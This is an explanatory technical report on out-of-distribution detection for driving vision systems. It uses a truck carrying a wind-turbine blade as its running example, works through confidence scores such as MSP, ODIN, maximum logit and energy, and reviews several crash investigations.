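# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in vision systems: the case of a truck with an unusual trailer

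## What out-of-distribution means, and where an unusual trailer falls

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine-learning task of recognising inputs unlike the data a system learned from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term to 2017 and gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie rather than label it as a dish. Similarly, the survey says that a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object or scene absent from its training images.

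The truck in this report's example is a tractor unit (the front part of an articulated lorry, with the cab and engine) towing a low-loader, a trailer whose bed sits close to the ground, with a single wind-turbine blade on it. The truck and trailer are 65 metres long in total, though this and all other figures for the truck are illustrative. A car with a camera comes up behind on a long bend, so the cab, trailer and blade are all in view. Engineers trained the car's vision system on images that contain many trucks but none like this one. Researchers define "out-of-distribution" in several ways, and the truck is out-of-distribution under some definitions but not others.

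### From image to label

A classifier gets from image to label in three steps, which Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, sets out with formulas. A neural network first converts the image x into a list of numbers z, its features; one network in Dietterich's slides has 384 of them. It then computes one raw number per class, the logit, by weighting the features and adding them up: ℓ_k = w_k · z for class k, with weights w_k that come from training. Finally the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

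p(k) = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The label is the class with the largest p(k).

Suppose the system has three classes, car, truck and bus, and the blade truck produces logits of 1, 6 and 3. The exponentials are about 2.7, 403 and 20, so softmax gives 0.6% for car, 94.7% for truck and 4.7% for bus. Logits of −4, 1 and −2 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The three percentages add up to 100, so none is left for "none of these". Softmax also divides the full 100% among car, truck and bus when the object is a deer or a sofa on the carriageway, often giving one of them a high percentage.

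An object detector must locate objects as well as classify them. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which presents a collection of hazardous road scenes, describes two common designs. One-stage detectors predict class scores and box coordinates at every position in the image. Two-stage detectors first pick out candidate regions, then classify each region and adjust its box. Most detectors of both kinds have a fixed list of classes. An object outside that list can get a wrong label, or no box at all, because training usually treats unknown objects as background.

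People choose the list of classes, and their choices differ between datasets. In the driving dataset from Waymo, a self-driving car company, annotators label every recognisable vehicle as "vehicle", so a detector trained on those labels cannot mistake a truck for a bus. The *dataset overview* for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, lists truck and trailer as separate classes, so someone has to write a rule for which class a towed low-loader belongs to.

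### In and out of the distribution

Training images come from a particular source, meaning certain cameras on certain roads over some period. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from that same source, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Yang and colleagues describe the source as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. This distribution can change in two ways.

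Under covariate shift, the images change but the classes stay the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. Under semantic shift, the images contain classes that were absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and gives a driving example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle class. Night-time is a covariate shift, since the categories may be familiar but performance will probably drop. A bicycle at night could therefore involve both shifts.

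Most OOD research concerns semantic shift because, according to Yang and colleagues, engineers want a classifier to cope with covariate shift. The classifier should still label a truck in fog as "truck", and a detector that rejects every foggy truck works against that aim. Yang and colleagues also offer a wider definition, under which the detector should catch any input that the model cannot generalise to or is not meant to. For medical images, where a mistake can have serious consequences, that can include every departure from the training data.

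Researchers also grade new classes by how closely they resemble the known ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call inputs near OOD if they are similar to the familiar ones in some way and far OOD if they are plainly different. For a system that has learned cars, trucks and buses, a road roller is near OOD and a deer is far OOD. Near cases tend to be harder because only fine details separate them from the known classes. Dietterich similarly observes that telling two image collections apart is usually easier than spotting a new class within one collection, because separate collections differ in subject matter and in how people gathered the images.

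Anomaly detection is a neighbouring field that is easily confused with OOD detection. An outlier is an input that differs strongly from the rest, but it may still come from a sparse region of the training distribution. If the training set held three blade transports among a million images, a fourth would be an outlier but still ID. Definitions of "anomaly" vary. Dietterich defines it as a data point from a different process than the normal data, which is close to the definition of OOD above. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, uses "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably for anything from a strange object to an unusual traffic scenario.

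The blade truck is already hard to classify. No training image shows one, but the same camera cars might well have filmed one if they had spent another year on the same motorways. The truck is therefore a rare ID input if the distribution includes everything the cars could have filmed, but it is new compared with the images the engineers actually have. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, go further and argue that only the training images themselves are unambiguously ID. When they brightened the test photographs of a standard ten-class image set in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with nothing to mark the step at which the photographs left the distribution.

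### Three outputs for one truck

The detector in the following car might produce any of these:

- A: one "truck" box around tractor, trailer and blade together.
- B: a confident "truck" box around the cab only, with no box on the trailer or the blade.
- C: one box around the whole combination, with the wrong class, say "bus".

By class, the vehicle is a truck, and the system has a truck class. There is no semantic shift, so a detector that follows the mainstream definition of OOD should accept the input, and an alarm would count as a mistake. Yang and colleagues tell benchmark builders to build OOD sets without labels that overlap with the training classes, which excludes trucks like this one.

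Detectors can still do badly on objects from known classes. The CODA paper separates new classes, such as dogs, from novel instances of common classes, which would include an overturned truck. Li and colleagues write that detectors should recognise these novel instances but often fail to. They measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box fits. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, reached 50.7% on the test set of its own training data and 28.7% on CODA's common-class objects. Some of that drop comes from how the team chose the objects. For 1,057 of the 1,500 scenes, it discarded candidates that an existing detector had already found, so the remaining objects are skewed towards ones that detectors miss. The figures are therefore good evidence that detectors can fail on a familiar class, but they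 are not a reliable guide to how often this happens on an ordinary drive.

Judged by appearance, the truck is new and the detector should flag it, even for output A, where the system has got everything right and an alarm has no benefit in that frame.

Where the vehicle ends and how it will move matter much more to the driver behind than its class or appearance. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two predicted boxes for a truck ahead that are equally wrong by the standard measures of overlap and distance error. One of them is dangerous because it places the truck too far away and leaves its near side uncovered. The paper's criterion requires the predicted box to enclose the true one from the car's viewpoint, and to lie no farther away than the true one on a map seen from above.

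Output B fails both parts badly. If the tip of the blade is 30 metres ahead of the car and the tractor takes up the front 7 metres of the combination, the cab-only box puts the nearest part of the truck about 88 metres away and leaves the 58 metres of trailer and blade in between without a box. The class label is correct, and the box is correct in a narrow sense, since it does contain a cab.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of criterion tracks danger better than the usual scores. Liao and colleagues compared several metrics with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where a detector's errors affect the simulated driving. Mean average precision, the standard detection score, correlated with the collision rate at 0.70 in absolute value. A combined score that includes their coverage criterion reached 0.93. The metric is the team's own and the collisions are simulated, so the gap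 deserves some caution.

Output C is harder to judge. Its box covers the right stretch of road, which is enough for a planner that only has to avoid occupied space. A planner that predicts motion from the class may still predict it wrongly, because a bus and a 65-metre combination move differently through a bend.

Guérin and colleagues propose to settle such cases by asking only whether the model is right. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs x where its output f(x) equals the truth Ω(x), and propose that a monitor should flag everything outside it. Their formulas are for classification; for a detector, the truth has to include the object's extent, or output B would count as correct. By this definition, the same truck can be in scope for one network and out of scope for another. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) likewise holds that whether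 a sample is OOD depends on the model as well as the data.

| Definition | A: whole truck boxed | B: cab only | C: wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | accept | accept | accept |
| New appearance | flag | flag | flag |
| Model is wrong | accept | flag | flag |
| Extent or motion misjudged | accept | flag | depends on the planner |

To measure how much novelty and error overlap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image, on 27 OOD datasets with two network designs. On the datasets of new classes, it caught less than 93% of the networks' errors in the median case. The errors it missed were on ordinary ID images. Under covariate shift, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly. The images were small and had one label each, so the percentages do not carry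 over to road scenes, but the same reasoning applies. A perfect novelty detector would accept an image of an ordinary truck even if the vision system had drawn the truck's bounding box incorrectly.

Correctness also has a drawback as a target, because the correct output, Ω(x), isn't available on the road. Test engineers can use it to grade a monitor afterwards, as Guérin and colleagues intend, but the monitor itself has to rely on signs available at the time, such as unfamiliarity. A detector can also be correct by luck. If it is right in one frame and wrong in the next, an alarm during the first frame was still useful.

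*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes inputs outside the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for, from gaps in the model. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a sign that the car should handle but the model failed to learn is a gap. If the manufacturer approved the car for motorways on which blade transports travel, these trucks are inside the domain and output B is a gap.

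### Scores, thresholds and a misleading name

Whatever definition its designers choose, an OOD detector reduces its evidence to one number per input, the OOD score. If a high score means familiar, the detector flags every input whose score falls below a threshold. Here are ten illustrative scores for a system that has learned cars, trucks and buses, with the blade truck counted as unfamiliar because of its appearance:

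| Object | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 0.95 | familiar |
| Box truck | 0.90 | familiar |
| Truck with wind-turbine blade | 0.80 | unfamiliar |
| City bus | 0.78 | familiar |
| Car partly behind a van | 0.75 | familiar |
| Road roller | 0.60 | unfamiliar |
| Truck half hidden by a bridge pier | 0.50 | familiar |
| Horse-drawn cart | 0.40 | unfamiliar |
| Sofa on the carriageway | 0.30 | unfamiliar |
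| Deer | 0.10 | unfamiliar |

With a threshold of 0.70, the detector flags four of the five unfamiliar objects and misses the blade truck. It also flags the half-hidden truck. The false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags, is therefore one in five, or 20%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. The five familiar and five unfamiliar objects in the table form 25 pairs. Two familiar objects outscore the blade truck, four outscore the road roller, and all five outscore each of the cart, the sofa and the deer. The familiar object therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 84%.

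FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better. With only five familiar objects, all five have to pass to reach 95%, which lowers the threshold to 0.50. The blade truck and the road roller then pass too, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%.

The letters stand for "false positive rate". Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar object that the detector missed. Anyone who thinks of an alarm as the positive result will read the number backwards. Dietterich uses the opposite convention. To calculate his false-alarm rate at 95% detection, he sets the threshold high enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then finds the share of familiar ones that the detector flags by mistake. On the ten scores above, the threshold has to be just over 0.80, so the detector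 also flags the bus, the partly hidden car and the half-hidden truck, giving a false-alarm rate of 60%.

These figures depend on the definition we choose. If we define familiar objects by class, the blade truck joins the familiar group, leaving six familiar objects and four unfamiliar ones. AUROC then rises from 84% to 96% (23 of 24 pairs) and FPR95 falls from 40% to 25%, even though every score in the table stays the same.

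## Deciding what must be flagged: evidence from road incidents

Before engineers can measure a detector, they have to decide which failures it should catch. Crash reports help because some describe step by step how a system responded to an unusual vehicle. For each crash, engineers can ask what the system detected, what it got wrong, and whether an alarm for unfamiliar appearance would have helped.

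Some of these reports are more independent than others. In the United States, a company that recalls vehicles describes the defect itself in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates crashes and determines their probable cause.

### A pickup towed backwards

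On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup, several minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards in Phoenix, Arizona. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and the second car hit the pickup while it was still across more than one lane. Both collisions happened at low relative speed. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that neither car had riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

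Waymo attributed the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. According to the filing, the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned well away from straight ahead, so the vehicle stayed at an angle instead of following in line behind the tow truck. On a pickup facing backwards, the rearmost axle is the front one, whose wheels steer.

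Waymo did not say in either document how its software labelled the pair, or whether it drew one bounding box or two. But software can only predict the motion of something it has detected, so the failure came after detection.

To illustrate how it could have happened, suppose the pickup moves at 10 metres per second with its long axis pointing 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. A predictor that projects vehicles' motion along their long axis would place it 6.8 metres to the side after two seconds, almost two lanes over. This predicted path clears the lane, so it gives the planner no reason to brake. The real pickup, however, continues up the road at the same angle, half in the lane.

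A detector for unfamiliar appearance might not have flagged the pickup and tow truck. Both are common vehicles, so the detector could have accepted them if it scored each one separately. Scoring them together might have raised a flag, but the planner would still have had a wrong prediction of where the pickup was going.

The prediction errors were a better warning sign. In the illustrative case, the software is wrong by almost seven metres every two seconds because the pickup never straightens out. A monitor could detect this by comparing each prediction with the vehicle's later position, without data on what tow trucks look like. It would need several seconds of tracking before the contact, and Waymo's filing does not give the timing.

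The second collision also suggests that one car's alarm could help other cars. The first collision had already revealed a problem with this tow truck, and a warning could have reached other Waymo cars nearby minutes before the second collision.

Waymo updated its cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The recall it filed that February covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

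The blade truck could cause the same kind of error. On a bend, its trailer and tractor point in different directions, and some blade trailers have steered rear axles, so the load does not simply follow the cab.

### A bus whose front half disappeared

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The Robot Report gives the speed as about 10 mph. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise set out the sequence:

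1. The bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and the software detected both its front and rear sections.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front section.
3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

Cruise traced the error to a software release from January 2023 and replaced it two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 units.

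City buses are common in San Francisco, and an appearance score would probably have marked this one as familiar. The rear of the bus was in view throughout, but the software went wrong by relying too heavily on an assumption about the part it could no longer detect.

Comparing predictions with observations would have helped here too. Suppose, again for illustration, that the bus is moving at 8 metres per second and starts to slow by 2 metres per second every second. If the software predicts constant speed, it calculates that the rear of the bus will advance 16 metres in two seconds. The rear advances 12 metres, so the prediction is off by 4 metres.

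Any vehicle that brakes unexpectedly produces an error like this, so a monitor that raised an alarm each time would do so in every queue of traffic. Instead, it has to flag errors that continue after the predictor has had time to adjust, as they seem to have done in both Phoenix and San Francisco.

### A semitrailer across the road

The Waymo and Cruise software had detected the vehicles their cars hit, but a Tesla Model S failed to detect a semitrailer before hitting it near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The truck was turning left across the highway when the car struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road.

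Two explanations circulated soon afterwards. The Daily Beast's *driver killed in self driving car crash* (2016) quotes Tesla's statement that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Fatality* (2016) reports a later remark from Tesla that the system had mistaken the trailer's high, wide side for an overhead sign. Missing the trailer is a different failure from detecting something and misjudging it, but both explanations could be true if one concerns the camera and the other the radar.

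The federal investigation does not fully support either explanation. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car did not brake or give a warning. The only camera images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event, so nobody could check how the trailer had appeared in the camera's images. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. White paint could still have had poor contrast with the sky, but the NTSB's explanation was that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

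The NTSB confirmed the part of Tesla's account about the failure to detect the truck, but not the part about the bright sky. Overdrive's *NTSB*, an article in the trucking press, says that the board confirmed the account without making this distinction. CleanTechnica repeats the truck driver's claim that he heard a film playing in the car. The NTSB found no evidence that the car driver had been using any of the devices it examined, although damage made the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive. It could not determine why he was inattentive. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation.

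NHTSA's *Investigation PE 16-007* (2017) reports that Tesla's automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera system classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rears, in which the side of a trailer did not count as a true target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing ahead. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its automatic braking was designed for crossing traffic. The agency closed the investigation without identifying a defect.

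Semitrailers are common on American highways, but this one was unfamiliar to the camera system because of the side facing the camera. An appearance-based alarm that scored every region of the image might have flagged the trailer, though nobody can test this without images of the crash. An alarm that scored only objects the vision system had already found would have missed it, because the system had not detected the trailer.

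The alarm would also have had to lead to braking. The NTSB describes a function that could brake for an object in the car's path even if the camera system could not classify it. The radar also had to detect the object, so an alarm from the camera alone would not have been enough. Manufacturers had a reason to be strict, since they design these systems to avoid braking for false targets, according to NHTSA.

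The car probably had enough time to stop. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, in which the car covered about 230 metres. Assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s², an illustrative figure for hard braking on a dry road, the car needed about 78 metres to stop from 74 mph. An alarm three seconds before impact, at about 100 metres, would have left enough room to stop if automatic braking began immediately, but a driver who took two seconds to react would still have hit the trailer.

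A similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 weakens the case for bright sky as the main cause of such failures, because it happened before sunrise. A Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a crossing semitrailer at 69 mph, killing the Tesla's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports, based on information from Tesla, that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck and that its detections never matched the radar data. Intermittent detection and detection by only one sensor are both warning signs that a system can use without measuring how unfamiliar the trailer looks.

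### A wrong label and a possible wrong outline

A video that spread online in 2022 shows a Tesla following a horse-drawn carriage, which appears on the car's display as a truck. The video shows no crash, and it is much weaker evidence than a crash investigation. A display can only show the shapes its designers gave it, and the driving software may use information that never reaches the screen. But if the software did classify the carriage as a truck, this is the sort of error that novelty detection is best suited to catch, because the system has no class for the carriage and a horse in harness looks very different from a truck.

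As with output C, the harm depends on whether the planner uses the class to predict motion. If it does, it may predict that the carriage will accelerate like a truck, or it may leave too little room for a frightened horse.

Confirmed crashes caused by a wrong outline are harder to find. One possible case involves Avride, which supplies self-driving cars to Uber. KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) reports that an Avride car hit a parked truck's door in Dallas in December 2025, causing a minor injury. If the door was open, the software may have located the truck correctly but left the door out of the outline. The article does not give the cause, so this is a guess.

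In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride that covers several behaviours, including how the cars respond to stationary objects that partly block the lane (NHTSA, *Investigation PE26003*). Avride's recall of 223 units that August does not settle the question of the door, because the recall notice concerns cars that change lanes or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance (NHTSA, 2026).

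Output B, the box around the cab alone, has a similar geometry. The cab looks ordinary, so an appearance score computed inside the box may be high. To find the trailer and blade, a detector would have to examine the road around the box or compare the box with distance measurements.

### A flooded road that the car did detect

Some failures need no new alarm because the system already detects the hazard but doesn't respond adequately. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car entered a flooded section of road in Texas. ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) says that the road had a 40 mph limit and that the car drove in at reduced speed. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles and wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable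 flooded lane".

By that description, the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. An OOD detector would have added a second warning to a system that had not acted properly on the first. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the cars operate and updated their maps, but did not change detection. These measures did not end the problem. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that in May the company paused service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta.

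Engineers cannot always separate detection from response so clearly. Waymo filed another recall in July 2026 because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Better novelty detection could help only with the recognition failure.

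### Why fixing each case is not enough

Waymo and Cruise each fixed their software after a collision. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that adding rare cases to the training data as they turn up may never make a vehicle safe enough. The outcome depends on how rare cases such as towed pickups, articulated buses and blade trucks are distributed.

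In this illustration, two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 kilometres on average. The first fleet faces 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million kilometres. After 10 million kilometres, it has met each kind about ten times, and if engineers fix them all, the surprises stop.

The second fleet faces 10,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per billion kilometres. After 10 million kilometres, it has also met about 100 surprises, but almost all are of different kinds. Engineers fix those 100 kinds, which leaves 9,900. The fleet now meets a surprise every 101,000 kilometres instead of every 100,000, so the fixes have reduced the rate by only 1%.

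Roads resemble the second fleet if they produce very many kinds of rare event, each of them very unlikely. Koopman concludes that a vehicle also needs to detect when it has met a surprise, so that it can stay safe without a fix for that case.

The main weakness of the arithmetic is that it treats every kind of surprise as separate, when one fix can cover many kinds. If Waymo taught its software that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it, whatever direction it faces, the fix would also work for boats and caravans. The number of remaining surprises depends on how well the software generalises as well as on the roads. In February 2024, Waymo said it had driven over 10 million fully autonomous miles and called the Phoenix configuration exceptionally rare. We cannot tell from one such case how many others are left.

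A list of the ways perception can fail is a better specification for a detector than a list of strange objects, which would be much longer and which nobody could complete. The incidents above suggest four such failures, and the blade truck could cause any of them. The incidents do not show how common each failure is, because collisions are much more likely to be publicly reported than harmless errors.

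| Failure | Example | Would an appearance-based alarm help? | Alarm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object missed | Semitrailers at Williston and Delray Beach | Only if it scores image regions as well as detected objects | Something in the road has no box, or the sensors disagree about it |
| Wrong class | Horse-drawn carriage shown as a truck | Yes, if the object looks unlike the known classes | The object does not resemble its assigned class |
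| Wrong extent | Output B; possibly the truck door in Dallas | Often not, because the part inside the box looks ordinary | Part of the object lies outside its box |
| Wrong motion | Towed pickup in Phoenix; articulated bus in San Francisco | Unreliable for the pickup, unlikely for the bus | The object repeatedly fails to move as predicted |

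## Using the classifier's own confidence, and why it misses novelty

To catch errors like the Tesla's display of a horse-drawn carriage as a truck, a vision system needs to flag objects that do not resemble their assigned class. The methods that need the least computation reuse numbers the classifier has already produced. If the highest probability or the logits are low, the object may be unfamiliar. Engineers can add a score of this kind to any trained classifier without retraining it, and the simplest scores take only a few extra calculations per object.

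Suppose the car's system has four classes: car, truck, bus and pedestrian. An ordinary truck produces logits of 2, 9, 4 and −1 in that order, and the truck with the wind-turbine blade produces −1, 5, 0 and −3 (all illustrative). The system correctly labels both "truck". To flag an unfamiliar appearance, the engineers need a score that is clearly lower for the blade truck.

### Four scores from the same logits

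Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

MSP = max_k p(k)

Hendrycks and Gimpel reasoned that a classifier tends to give a higher top probability to images it classifies correctly than to images it misclassifies or images from a different dataset. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then tested it on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and photographs of scenes from another collection. The top probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), separated the two with an AUROC of 95%.

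The confidence score can rank familiar inputs above novel ones even where it is useless as a probability. One classifier for handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average top probability of 91%, but it usually gave real digits even higher values, so AUROC was still 90%.

For the two trucks, MSP is 0.992 and 0.991. No sensible threshold fits between them. As in the earlier three-class example, only the differences between logits matter, which is easier to see when we divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(ℓ_max), as *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) does:

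MSP = 1 / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j − ℓ_max)

For both trucks, the truck logit is 5 above the next highest, bus. The truck logit is much lower for the blade truck, 5 instead of 9, but its other logits are lower too, so the drop cancels out.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It works in three steps:

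1. Divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
2. Work out for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the top probability, and shift the pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction.
3. Run the altered image through the network and use its top probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

A high temperature keeps the probabilities away from 1, where MSP gives very different objects nearly the same score. With T = 10 and no change to the pixels, the ordinary truck scores 0.405 and the blade truck 0.384, a gap more than ten times as wide as before. The pixel shift helps because it tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

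ODIN has two practical drawbacks. Step 2 needs an extra backward pass through the network and step 3 an extra forward pass, which is a lot of computation for a car that has to score dozens of objects many times a second. The bigger problem is that its settings were tuned using unfamiliar images. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method searched 21 values of ε on a half-and-half mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, and repeated the search for each unfamiliar dataset in the benchmark. To do the same, engineers would need a representative set of the strange vehicles their cars will meet, which is hard to collect without knowing in advance what those vehicles will be. *Generalized ODIN* chooses ε from familiar images alone.

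The maximum logit skips the softmax altogether:

MaxLogit = max_k ℓ_k

The maximum logit is 9 for the ordinary truck and 5 for the blade truck. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) because softmax splits probability among similar classes. Suppose the engineers divide "truck" into five classes, such as tanker and tipper, and a truck in fog produces a logit of 9 for each. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls from 0.992 to about 0.20, though the object is still just a truck, while the maximum logit stays at 9.

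The benefit depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for the maximum logit, which is no real difference. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related. On ImageNet, *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) gives 78.8% for MSP and 82.2% for the maximum logit with ResNet-50, a widely used network.

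The energy score combines all the logits:

Energy score = log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The name comes from physics, where low-energy states are more likely. Weitang Liu and colleagues, who proposed the score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), define energy as the negative of this expression, so familiar inputs should have low energy and a high score. The ordinary truck scores 9.01 and the blade truck 5.01. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with real images. A familiar image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

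Energy, maximum logit and MSP have a simple relationship:

log MSP = MaxLogit − Energy score

When MSP is close to 1, its logarithm is close to zero, so the energy score and the maximum logit are almost equal. They never differ by more than the logarithm of the number of classes, which is about 1.4 for four classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The choice between them therefore matters little for a system with few classes.

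Liu and colleagues also use the relationship to argue against MSP. If we read the energy score as the log-probability of the image plus a constant, then a more typical image should have a higher energy score. It also tends to have a higher maximum logit. The log of MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score, so the two increases partly cancel.

That reading gives ordinary classifiers too much credit. The usual training loss for an image with the correct label y is the energy score minus ℓ_y. Adding 3 to all four logits leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly set the overall level that the energy score measures. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that training nevertheless helps to push familiar images towards low energy (a high energy score). This side effect is helpful, but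 it doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images will get lower scores.

Here are the two trucks again, with a third case in which the blade truck's logits are twice as large:

| Object | Logits (car, truck, bus, pedestrian) | MSP | MSP at T = 10 | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 2, 9, 4, −1 | 0.992 | 0.405 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Blade truck | −1, 5, 0, −3 | 0.991 | 0.384 | 5 | 5.01 |
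| Blade truck, logits doubled | −2, 10, 0, −6 | 0.99995 | 0.534 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the third row, the blade truck looks more familiar than the ordinary one on every score. A better formula cannot fix this, because the classifier produces logits like those of a very clear truck.

### How an unfamiliar object can produce large logits

Part of the explanation is that softmax uses exponentials. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot, so softmax rarely spreads probability evenly, whatever the input. But that does not explain why the logits of an unfamiliar object would be large or far apart.

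*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and non-zero, the network is a linear formula plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, with one such formula in each.

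If we multiply any input x by a growing number α, the input moves outwards along a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, and each is convex, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. For example, if the truck logit in that region is 2α + 1, the bus logit is α + 2, and the other two are far below, the gap between truck and bus is α − 1. Softmax then gives truck 73% at α = 2, 98% at α = 5, and 99.99% at α = 10. The top probability approaches 100% unless two or more logits tie for the fastest growth, which is why the result holds "almost always".

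The maximum logit and the energy score also rise in this example, to about 21 at α = 10, but the result is a more serious problem for MSP. If all the logits fell as α grew, with the truck logit falling most slowly, the other two scores would drop while MSP still approached 100%.

The theorem also has limited bearing on photographs. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so nobody can multiply a picture of a truck by ten and still have a valid image, and the line may leave the space of real images long before the last region begins. Hein and colleagues treat images as a separate, bounded case, for which they propose a training method that forces confidence down away from the training data. The blade truck is unfamiliar because of its shape, and its pixels are no brighter than other trucks'. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fade with distance, but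 it does not predict what the network will do with this truck.

A related effect can occur inside the network, where features have no such ceiling. If the logits are weighted sums of the features, with no added constants, doubling every feature doubles every logit. A blade dozens of metres long could scale the logits in this way if it strongly activated features the network normally uses for the long, straight edges of a trailer. The result would look like the third row of the table.

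### What calibration can and cannot promise

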